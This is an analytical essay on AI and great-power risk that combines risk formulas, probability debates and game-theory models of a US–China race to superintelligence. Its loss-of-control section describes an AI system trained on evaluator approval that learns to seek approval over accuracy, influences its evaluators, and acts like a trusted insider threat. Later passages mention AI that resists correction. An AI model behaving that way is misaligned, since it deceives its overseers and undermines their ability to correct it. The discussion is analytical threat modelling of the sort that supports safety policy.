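The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence to AI and global security. Threat covers the actors who might do harm, with their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses in technology, institutions and infrastructure that let a threat do damage, and consequence is the harm that results. Because the terms multiply, a government can lower the risk by working on whichever is easiest to change. For example, hotlines made nuclear powers less vulnerable to misreading each other, while treaties such as New START limited the possible consequences by capping arsenals.

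A crisis between the United States and China fits the formula fairly well. The rival's forces and intentions are the threat, a warning system prone to false alarms is a vulnerability, and the deaths in a war are the consequence. AI could worsen all three by strengthening cyber weapons, introducing warning software whose workings officers cannot examine, and leaving less time to halt an exchange once it starts.

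Loss of control fits badly into a framework that multiplies threat by vulnerability. The Federation of American Scientists treats threat as intent multiplied by capability, so if nobody intends harm, the threat and the risk are both zero, however weak the safeguards. Yet loss of control could begin in that situation, because vulnerabilities in how people build and oversee an AI system could create the threat by giving the system harmful aims. During training, developers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as evaluators' approval, and the system may learn to seek approval rather than accuracy. During testing, a system that can predict its evaluators' judgments may learn to influence them. After release, users give it credentials, tools and memory. The Federation of American Scientists compares such a system to an insider threat, someone who already has trusted access.

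Suppose, for illustration, that threat rises in proportion to vulnerability. Risk, as the product of the two, then depends on the square of vulnerability, so halving the weaknesses in control cuts risk to a quarter. An analyst who treated threat and vulnerability as independent would expect risk to fall only by half, and would undervalue work on control.

The terms are not fully independent in war either. In a security dilemma, a state's defences affect its rival's intentions, and a false alarm can make a rival that meant no harm look like an attacker. The Federation of American Scientists calls the formula a heuristic for reasons like these. Unlike a rival state, however, a hostile AI would exist only because of a software failure.

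Scholars also disagree about how far organisations can reduce vulnerability. Normal accident theory predicts accidents in any system whose parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly linked that failures spread faster than operators can contain them. High-reliability theory draws on studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, where discipline and constant learning have kept hazardous work safe. The Federation of American Scientists points out that both theories assume people remain in charge. A good safety record with nuclear weapons is therefore limited evidence that the same habits would work on an AI system that resists correction.

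Consequence has several dimensions. The Federation of American Scientists separates the size of a harm from its timing and from how deeply and for how long it affects political, economic and social systems. A nuclear exchange could kill millions in a day, while a gradual loss of control over AI might kill nobody at first but prove impossible to reverse. The formula provides no way to convert one kind of harm into an equivalent amount of the other.

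### The dispute over probabilities

Multiplying the terms requires a number for each, and critics doubt that forecasters can supply them for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no forecaster can justify to a sceptic any estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI. Insurers predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles such an extinction. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones because they understand the physics, but there is no such theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent.

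A forecaster's track record doesn't help much in judging their forecasts of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But the habit affects few questions and lowers the score only slightly on each, so the two forecasters' overall scores would barely differ. If the lowest permitted answer is ε, the number of forecasts needed to detect the habit grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic scoring rule and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. For a minimum of 1 per cent, that is about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and about a trillion under the Brier score. The same problem affects forecasts of human extinction through nuclear war.

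Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a percentage based on a hunch is not enough. They worry that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1 per cent estimate would seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

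The main reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Friedman (2019) argues in *War and Chance* that nobody can logically support a foreign policy decision without believing its chance of success is high enough to make it worthwhile. Leaving the number out can hide a disagreement. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the report meant this as a warning, and later said the chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. The commandant of the Marine Corps thought it meant the plan should work, and President Kennedy came to believe the chiefs had endorsed it.

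Using numbers doesn't end such disagreements, though. In 2011, President Obama's advisers put the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at anywhere from 30 to 95 per cent. Obama reportedly said that the debate had produced "not more certainty but more confusion".

Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, uses the argument about implied probabilities against Narayanan and Kapoor. They predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and what range they mean. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that nuclear escalation has no clear set of past cases either, and that forecasts are still useful because people can update them. The site's estimate that Russia would invade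 Ukraine rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. This is good evidence about short-term geopolitical forecasts, which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept, but it provides little evidence about forecasts of extinction.

The reply is effective against anyone who wants to do without probabilities altogether, but it doesn't make any particular estimate reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor object to these estimates because they have too little evidence behind them, not because they object in principle to probabilities for unique events.

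The two dangers differ in how much the historical record can narrow estimates of their probability. According to *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a forum post, astronomers can collect enough data on asteroids that did not strike to override any initial estimate. Nuclear war is an intermediate case. If the chance of nuclear use in war had been 5 per cent in every year since 1945, the odds of getting through 81 years without it would have been under 2 per cent, so the record counts strongly against a rate that high. But the odds would have been 67 per cent at a yearly rate of 0.5 per cent and 92 per cent at 0.1 per cent, so the record barely distinguishes between those rates. There is no comparable record for ASI because nobody has built one.

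A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that climate scientists can describe what would happen if nobody tried to limit emissions, but AI forecasters have no such baseline because companies make their systems controllable as part of ordinary product development. An estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe is therefore hard to interpret, and of little use for choosing between policies, unless the forecaster states what they assume people will do about the risk.

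Analysts also can't yet list all the events that need a probability. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one team regularly write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the likelihood and cost of each. They base this on a US government exercise in which insurers estimated their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, given the street corner, the quantity of caesium and the wind speed. The case for the method is theoretical so far, but it suggests that an assessment limited to existing scenarios will probably miss more of the danger from AI than of the danger from war, because strategists have written nuclear war scenarios for decades.

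### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much its author knows. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and so does a coin biased in an unknown direction. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers this harmless because anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind the number can ask. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that policymakers always ask and describes a mathematical way to record the answer.

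Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One of the three visible sides has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable probability of rolling a star. Belief is the degree to which the evidence supports a star, which is 1/6 because only one of the six sides definitely has one. Plausibility is 4/6 because two sides are definitely blank and the other four have or could have a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from ignorance about the hidden sides. If the person could see all six, Belief, Plausibility and probability would be equal.

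An analyst can describe any danger in the same way, by dividing a total of 1 into evidence that it will happen (*C*), evidence that it will not (*N*) and ignorance (*I*):

Belief = *C*

Plausibility = *C* + *I* = 1 − *N*

Probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

The table lists both dangers alongside the die. The figures for the dangers are invented, based on the assumption that analysts know much more about how wars start than about how people might lose control of future AI.

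| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| War (invented) | 0.048 | 0.752 | 0.2 | 4.8% | 6% | 24.8% |
| Loss of control (invented) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 2% | 10% | 82% |

With these figures, war ranks first on Belief, and loss of control ranks first on probability and Plausibility. Two officials who accept every number in the table could therefore set different priorities. One who acts only on positive evidence would put preventing war first, while one who guards against anything the evidence has not ruled out would start with AI.

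Analysts can also use the method to find where two groups disagree. Lohn's example is an earlier study in which a group concerned about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25 per cent and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent. Both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05 per cent. The sceptics might count nearly half the total as evidence against catastrophe and the other half as ignorance, while the concerned group might count almost everything as ignorance. They would then disagree only about the strength of the evidence against catastrophe. Nobody asked the groups the questions that would settle this, but Lohn suspects from their stated reasons that their Beliefs did differ.

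Combining several experts' assessments is harder. In one of Lohn's invented examples, two independent experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each assessment is ignorance, with no evidence against a catastrophe, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32 per cent. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.03 and on safety with 0.68, and the remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3 per cent and a Plausibility of 32 per cent. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 4.2 per cent for both. An analyst who knows only that the experts said "15" and "20" could therefore report a Belief anywhere from 3 to 32 per cent.

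Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that experts who give a Belief or a Plausibility are still trying to quantify the unknowable. Comparing two dangers adds another problem, because a danger can have a high Plausibility and a low Belief simply because nobody has studied it. Both figures are therefore biased by how much research exists. They are most useful side by side, to show where more evidence could change the ranking, and they don't replace the estimate of what a policy would change.

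### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that, over some period, a race between the United States and China would mean a 6 per cent chance of war and a 10 per cent chance of loss of control. Without a race, the chances would be 2 and 4 per cent. All these figures are invented. Suppose also that war and loss of control are independent within each case, so that once an analyst knows whether there is a race, neither event makes the other more or less likely. Then

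Chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − chance of war) × (1 − chance of loss of control)

The probability of at least one of the two catastrophes is 15.4 per cent with a race (1 − 0.94 × 0.90) and 5.9 per cent without one (1 − 0.98 × 0.96).

Because the race contributes to both dangers, separate assessments would undervalue ending it. A defence ministry that looked only at war would count a reduction of four percentage points, and an AI agency that looked only at loss of control would count six. Ending the race lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe by about 9.5 points, so each body might reject an agreement whose benefits to the government as a whole would outweigh its burdens. Game theory addresses whether two rivals could reach such an agreement.

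A shared cause also links the dangers when nobody knows whether there will be a race. If a race is as likely as not, the overall chances are 4 per cent for war and 7 per cent for loss of control. The chance of both is 0.34 per cent, the average of 0.6 per cent with a race and 0.08 per cent without, rather than the 0.28 per cent found by multiplying the overall chances. News of a war would raise the probability that a race is under way from 50 to 75 per cent, and therefore the chance of loss of control from 7 to 8.5 per cent, even if the war did nothing to cause loss of control.

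Double counting, by contrast, inflates the total. Adding 6 and 10 gives 16 per cent, which counts the 0.6 per cent chance of both events twice. That error is small, but a larger one arises if analysts enter the same catastrophe under both headings, such as a war started by an uncontrollable AI system. If one percentage point of the 6 and one of the 10 refer to that single event, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14.5 per cent, not 15.4.

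Now suppose the race continues and a government adopts a policy that halves the chance of loss of control to 5 per cent but doubles the chance of war to 12 per cent. Threats to sabotage a rival's unsafe projects might conceivably have these effects. The chance of at least one catastrophe becomes 1 − 0.88 × 0.95, or 16.4 per cent, slightly higher than without the policy.

That comparison treats the two catastrophes as equally bad. The next table counts a war as 100 units of harm and a loss of control as either 100 or 300, and adds the harms if both happen.

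| Invented case | War | Loss of control | At least one | Expected harm, equal weights | Expected harm, loss of control × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 6% | 10% | 15.4% | 16 | 36 |
| Race with the policy | 12% | 5% | 16.4% | 17 | 27 |
| No race | 2% | 4% | 5.9% | 6 | 14 |

If loss of control is three times as bad as war, the policy reduces expected harm by a quarter. It reduces expected harm only if loss of control counts for more than 1.2 times as much as war, since it adds six points of war risk and removes five of AI risk. The result is nearly as sensitive to the estimate of war risk. With equal weights, the policy would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of war by 80 per cent instead of 100, and no forecaster could reliably distinguish between those two figures. Ending the race is the best option under any weighting because it lowers both risks, although the example leaves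 out what would have to be given up to end it.

Analysts cannot choose the weights separately from the probabilities, because both depend on how they define loss of control. A brief loss of control is not three times as bad as a war between nuclear powers, while a permanent one might be far worse. But permanent loss of control is also less likely, so an analyst who counts only permanent cases to justify the triple weight must also lower the 10 per cent estimate. If it falls to 3 per cent, and the policy halves that to 1.5 per cent, expected harm at triple weight is 15 without the policy and 16.5 with it, so the policy again does more harm than good.

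## Game-theory models of the race

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists, philosophers and security analysts have used it to ask whether two states that both fear an AI catastrophe would race anyway. In their models, they take the dangers and rewards as given and work out what a self-interested state would do. The models do not estimate how likely a catastrophe or a war is. They give opposite answers, largely because they rest on different assumptions about how bad a catastrophe would be and what happens to a state that holds back.

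Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the founding model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each decides how much care to take. Taking care slows a team down, so a team with weaker research can catch up by being less careful. The risk of disaster rises with the number of teams and the hostility between them, and can also rise when teams know more about each other's progress. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that the 2016 model treats a disaster as no worse than total defeat by a rival. A state that thinks this way has little reason for restraint, and most later modellers have dropped the assumption.

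### RAND's model of two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND model the race as a single decision in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. One country develops AGI first and receives a payoff *A*. The other receives *B*, the benefit of adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*.

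A country that accelerates while its rival does not raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The improvement is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3. The gain from racing is then 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. The table gives one country's expected payoff at two levels of shared cost. For example, a country that accelerates alone when the shared cost is 1 gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 1, or 6.6.

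| Choices | Payoff if *c* = 1 | Payoff if *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 6 | 6 |
| This country accelerates alone | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| This country stays at baseline, rival accelerates | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 4 |

With a cost of 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does (6.6 beats 6, and 5 beats 3.4), so both accelerate and get 5, although both would get 6 if they stayed at baseline. With a cost of 2, each country prefers to stay at baseline if its rival does (6 beats 5.6), but still prefers to accelerate if its rival accelerates. This is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. It has two Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of choices that neither country would change alone. Either both stay at baseline or both accelerate, depending on what each expects of the other.

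The payoffs also determine how much trust a country needs. In this model, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*. With a cost of 2, this threshold is 1.6/2, or 80 per cent. With a cost of 10, it is 16 per cent. A trust dilemma with a modest shared cost can therefore be nearly as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma.

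In this model, safety research that makes fast development less dangerous could leave both countries worse off if it arrives while they are cooperating. Suppose that both are holding back when the loss from fast development is 2, and better safeguards reduce that loss to 1. Each country now gains by accelerating, so both do, and their payoffs fall from 6 to 5. If they were already racing, the same safeguards would raise their payoffs from 4 to 5.

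### When the choice repeats

Countries will make this choice more than once, so Abraham and colleagues also model development as a series of rounds. AGI has a probability *p* of not arriving in each round. If it doesn't, the countries collect the payoffs from their less advanced AI and go on to the next round. When AGI arrives, the game ends with the payoffs described above.

If each country has to pick one pace and keep to it, holding back is stable when

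[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *r*

where *r* is how much more a country earns per round when both stay at baseline than it would by accelerating alone. If *p* is 0.9, AGI takes ten rounds on average. With a cost of 1, the left-hand side is about 0.07, so caution needs to earn only a little extra each round to get the countries out of the prisoner's dilemma. But interim earnings can also destroy cooperation. With a cost of 2, an agreement that would be stable in a single round fails if accelerating earns more than about 0.04 extra per round. Firms that release products sooner probably do earn more in the short run, so a long wait for AGI doesn't necessarily favour restraint.

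Cooperation is easier if countries can respond to each other. Under a strategy called grim trigger, both stay at baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. Suppose that interim earnings are the same at either pace and the cost is 1. A country that cheats gets 6.6 if AGI arrives in that round and 5 if it arrives later. With *p* at 0.9, this averages 5.16, which is less than the 6 from keeping the agreement. Cheating is the better choice only if the chance of AGI arriving in the current round is above 62.5 per cent. Two countries can therefore cooperate even when the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma, as long as each would notice cheating quickly.

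The same arithmetic suggests that such an agreement would be weakest when it mattered most. Abraham and colleagues keep *p* constant but acknowledge that AGI may become more likely as knowledge accumulates. If both countries can foresee a round in which cheating will be advantageous, each has a reason to cheat in the round before, and the agreement may unravel.

### Why a worse catastrophe may not deter

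In RAND's model, a high enough shared cost makes cooperation possible. Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy. Two states watch the value of an AGI system, *V*, rise over time. The first to deploy one pays an investment *I*. With probability π the system is aligned and the leader takes the whole prize. Otherwise both states suffer ruin, *D*:

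Leader's payoff = π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower's payoff = −(1 − π)*D*

The follower suffers the same loss *D* from a disaster as the leader, so *D* cancels when a state compares the two positions. The state prefers to lead whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *D* is. A state that asked whether deployment was worth the risk at all would deploy only if *V* exceeded [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region" because states in it deploy even though they expect a net loss.

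Suppose *I* is 10, π is 0.8 and *D* is 100. A state afraid of coming second deploys once AGI is worth 12.5, although deployment is worth the risk only above 37.5. If ruin is ten times worse, so that *D* is 1,000, deployment is worth the risk only above 262.5, but the state still deploys at 12.5.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike normally survives, so its payoff from waiting is about zero, and the harm from a war does not cancel out when the state compares striking with waiting. The worse a nuclear war would be, the more a state would need to gain from striking first to justify it. If Tan is right, fear of the outcome restrains states from nuclear war in a way that it does not restrain them from deploying dangerous AI.

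Concern about safety can speed up the race. If a state believes its own system is more likely to be aligned than its rival's, it expects to gain an extra *D* × (π for its own system − π for the rival's) from going first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If the state puts its own chance at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, the premium is 10 with the figures above, which covers the whole investment. The state would then deploy AGI to keep the rival from deploying first, even if the technology were worth nothing to it. Both states can believe their own system is more likely to be aligned, though at least one must be wrong.

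The same cancellation occurs in Tan's model and RAND's, although their results seem to conflict. In RAND's model, if the rival accelerates, a country gains 1.6 by accelerating too, whether the shared harm is 1 or 1,000. The results differ because Tan assumes that if one state does not deploy, the other will, which rules out mutual restraint. Tan accepts that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins. The cancellation also depends on the follower's restraint having no effect on the risk. A state that held back might give its rival more time for testing, which would lower the risk for both, and the size of the catastrophe would then affect the state's choice again.

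Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example, a 40 per cent share would raise the value at which states deploy from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which deployment is worthwhile for both states together. The second is to make a developer post a bond that it forfeits if it deploys an uncertified system. To work fully, the bond would have to equal twice the cost of global ruin, which Tan acknowledges nobody could pay. Monitoring would calm the race while AGI was still distant, but could set off a final sprint when one side saw the other about to finish.

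### A pause from self-interest

Roussel and colleagues ask when a state would pause for purely selfish reasons. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard compete for ASI, and each either races or pauses. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1. Losing control of ASI does harm *C* to both states, and a *C* of 2 is twice as bad as a safe win is good. They assume that a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, and that a winner that paused has none. The capability gap Δ improves the frontrunner's odds of winning, and the uncertainty σ determines how far luck can outweigh capability and speed.

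Depending on these values, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds":

- **Safe Harmony:** catastrophe would be so costly that both pause.
- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears defeat more than catastrophe.
- **Trust:** both would pause if they were confident that the other would.
- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it.

For equal rivals, the two values of *C* that separate these worlds are

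Pause if the rival pauses: *C* > *W*(1 − e^(−*b*))/(2 × 0.15) − 1

Pause even if the rival races: *C* > 0.85*W*(e^*b* − 1)/(2 × 0.15) − 1

where *b* = 0.15/σ is the boost in speed from racing. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.2, *b* is 0.75, and a state that races against a pausing rival has a 68 per cent chance of winning. Pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival when *C* exceeds about 0.76, and the best reply to a racing one when it exceeds about 2.16. Below 0.76 both race, between the two values they are in a trust dilemma, and above 2.16 both pause without needing any trust.

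| Equal rivals | Pause if rival pauses | Pause even if rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | *C* above 0.76 | *C* above 2.16 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* above 1.59 | *C* above 8.86 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.2 | *C* above 0.23 | *C* above 1.22 |

A smaller prize for winning favours a pause. So does more uncertainty, because sprinting then does less to improve a state's odds. A capability gap can make a pause harder to secure. Suppose *W* stays at 1 and σ at 0.2, and *C* is 1.2. Equal rivals would be in the Trust world, where diplomacy could secure a pause. But if the frontrunner has a 73 per cent chance of winning when both pause, the rivals are in the Subversion world. The frontrunner then pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races regardless, so reassurance would not stop it.

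Safe Harmony has no counterpart in RAND's model, where both countries suffer the shared harm if either one accelerates, even if the careful one finishes first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's care matters. Restraint therefore has value even against a racing rival, because a state that pauses still has some chance of winning and preventing a catastrophe.

The low figure of 0.76 depends on a generous assumption about pausing. The paper describes a pause as a temporary halt to maximise safety, but in the model, if both states pause, one of them still wins ASI at no risk. A ban that lasted for decades would mean giving up the prize. If both states got nothing from pausing, and a lone racer were certain to win, the racer's expected payoff would be 0.85 − 0.15*C*, and *C* would have to exceed about 5.7 for restraint to be the better choice. The model therefore supports slow,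 careful development more strongly than an indefinite ban. Also, although the paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, someone always builds it in the model.

Roussel and colleagues think that states' perception of *C* is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, polls of the US public and the creation of national AI safety institutes. But *C* is a ratio, and the perceived prize may have grown too. In a January 2026 memorandum, the US Department of War ranked delay as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, which suggests that *C* is still low for at least one important institution.

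### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Advocates of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, whether or not they use the name. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because a state could break out too easily and gain too much by doing so. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes the dilemma by defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Because safety work slows capability growth, each state cuts safety work to the minimum. This conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of security, which has no term for a catastrophe. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while misalignment is a prospective one. That is a claim about how governments weigh the two risks, and it could be true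 of only some governments.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing undermines itself. That case assumes that ASI would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and aware of that prospect. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and derive three dangers from them: preventive attack, loss of control, and a threat to the winner's own political system. Even if the state kept control of its ASI, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their country, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

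They see only two ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war, apart from a race so close that its rivals expect to win. Its rivals might not understand what ASI means, but then there would be nobody to race against. Or the state might keep the project secret, but the data centres and energy involved make that unlikely. Protecting the research from spies would stop rivals from keeping pace by stealing it, but would also give them more reason to attack.

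Katzke and Futerman argue that, with dangers this large, both states would prefer that nobody build ASI, and each would build it only if it expected the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table matches their description only if the second state's payoff comes first.) Cooperating is then worthwhile for a state that thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to cooperate. For this reason, they say verification could be far from perfect.

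The 11 per cent comes from invented payoffs, though, and RAND's model with a cost of 2 gives 80 per cent for the same type of game. Katzke and Futerman also show how a rational state could end up racing. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own ASI, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. An agreement would change this decision only if it reduced the chance of a Chinese ASI below 10 per cent.

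Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong against anyone who holds both assumptions, but weaker against people who want a broad technological lead over China and doubt that any AI would be decisive. They acknowledge that this is a separate position and that it doesn't require a race to ASI.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher who posts on the forum LessWrong as ikaxas, reduces the dispute to one comparison. If neither side builds ASI, nothing changes and both get 0. If one side builds it, there is a probability *p* of doom for everyone, and otherwise the builder wins. Building is tempting against a rival that holds back only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, so the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma when

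*p* > value of winning / (value of winning + badness of doom)

Hunter Ash, an opponent of AI restrictions, had argued that deterrence could work only if the risk of doom were well above 50 per cent. ikaxas responded that the threshold depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the risk has to exceed 50 per cent, but if doom is nine times as bad, 10 per cent is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. Several heads of leading AI companies have given risk estimates that would meet the lower thresholds. One reader replied that winning might be as good as doom is bad for some leaders, such as one who hoped that ASI would prevent their own death from old age, and the threshold for them would return to 50 per cent.

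Ash also argued that states can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building AGI and using it are the same act, so a state that has held back cannot retaliate. ikaxas replies that the badness of losing does not appear in the formula and so cannot turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but the badness of losing does affect how much trust a state needs. Suppose *p* is 20 per cent and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it is more than 44 per cent sure that its rival will too. If losing is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 71 per cent. Ash's point is therefore a good reason to demand strong assurances, but not to think an agreement impossible.

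Those who see a trust dilemma have the better mathematical case, provided that leaders believe a catastrophe is both reasonably likely and much worse than defeat. Nothing in the models shows that leaders do believe this. Relatedly, Grace argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that although developers plainly are going fast and say they are racing, going fast is not clearly good for them, even selfishly. The models also can't be used to determine whether the two governments are in fact racing.

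### War as a separate danger

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish three risks for a state: a rival may overtake it, the race may cause a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. The formal models handle the first and third reasonably well but handle war badly. In RAND's model, the shared cost *c* combines misuse, misaligned AI and great-power conflict. A policy that made AI safer but war more likely could leave *c* unchanged, so the model would show no effect. The cost also falls on both countries only when AGI arrives, whereas a preventive attack would have to come earlier. Roussel and colleagues count only the cost of uncontrolled ASI. In their model, hostility between the states affects the winner's advantage, but no state can start a war.

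Separating the cost of misalignment from the cost of war can change the game. This example uses RAND's figures again, with a cost of 1 for misalignment whenever either country accelerates, and adds a cost for the risk of war. War might be more likely when one country races alone, because its rival fears being left behind, or when both race, because tension is higher. The table compares these two cases, with an invented war cost of 1 in the more dangerous situation and 0.2 in the other.

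| Choices | War likelier if one races alone | War likelier if both race |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 6 | 6 |
| This country accelerates alone | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| This country stays at baseline, rival accelerates | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Both accelerate | 4.8 | 4 |
| Type of game | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |

If a country racing alone provokes war, the risk of war deters each country from breaking an agreement not to race, so the agreement can hold. If war is instead provoked when both countries race, that risk does little to deter the first country from accelerating, and the two end up in a race that leaves both worse off. The models cannot show which case is closer to the truth, because that depends on how states react to shifts in power.

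Philip Root, also writing for RAND, includes conflict in a series of games between the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The first is a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries sabotage each other instead. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Root finds conditions in which the two countries might cooperate to stop AGI from spreading, but only after adding existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

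Repeating the game worsens the outcome in Root's sequence but can restore cooperation in RAND's earlier model. More rounds give countries more chances to punish cheating, but also more chances to attack, so the effect of repetition depends on which moves a model allows. Root's sequence also suggests that the prospect of new weapons and surprise attack pushes states towards competition, while the prospect of losing control of AI gives them a reason to stop. A payoff table can't show whether sabotage or a strike would work, because that is a military question.

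### Beliefs, rivals and winners

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. If they don't, one government that sees less danger is enough to start a race. Suppose one government believes the shared cost is 1 and the other believes it is 2. The first accelerates whatever the second does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but it knows the first will accelerate, so it does too, because 4 is better than 2.4. An agreement therefore requires each government to take the danger seriously and to believe that the other does. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They suggest that this complacency lowers the risk of preventive war but leads states to underestimate the risk of losing control, so a campaign to convince governments that superintelligence is coming could reduce the risk of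 losing control while increasing the risk of preventive war.

Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would leave less room for a pause. If a state needs to be 80 per cent confident that nobody else is racing, one rival that is 95 per cent likely to comply meets that threshold. Five such rivals acting independently do not, because the chance that all of them comply is about 77 per cent. Tan expects shared ruin to cancel out for any number of players, since everyone suffers it.

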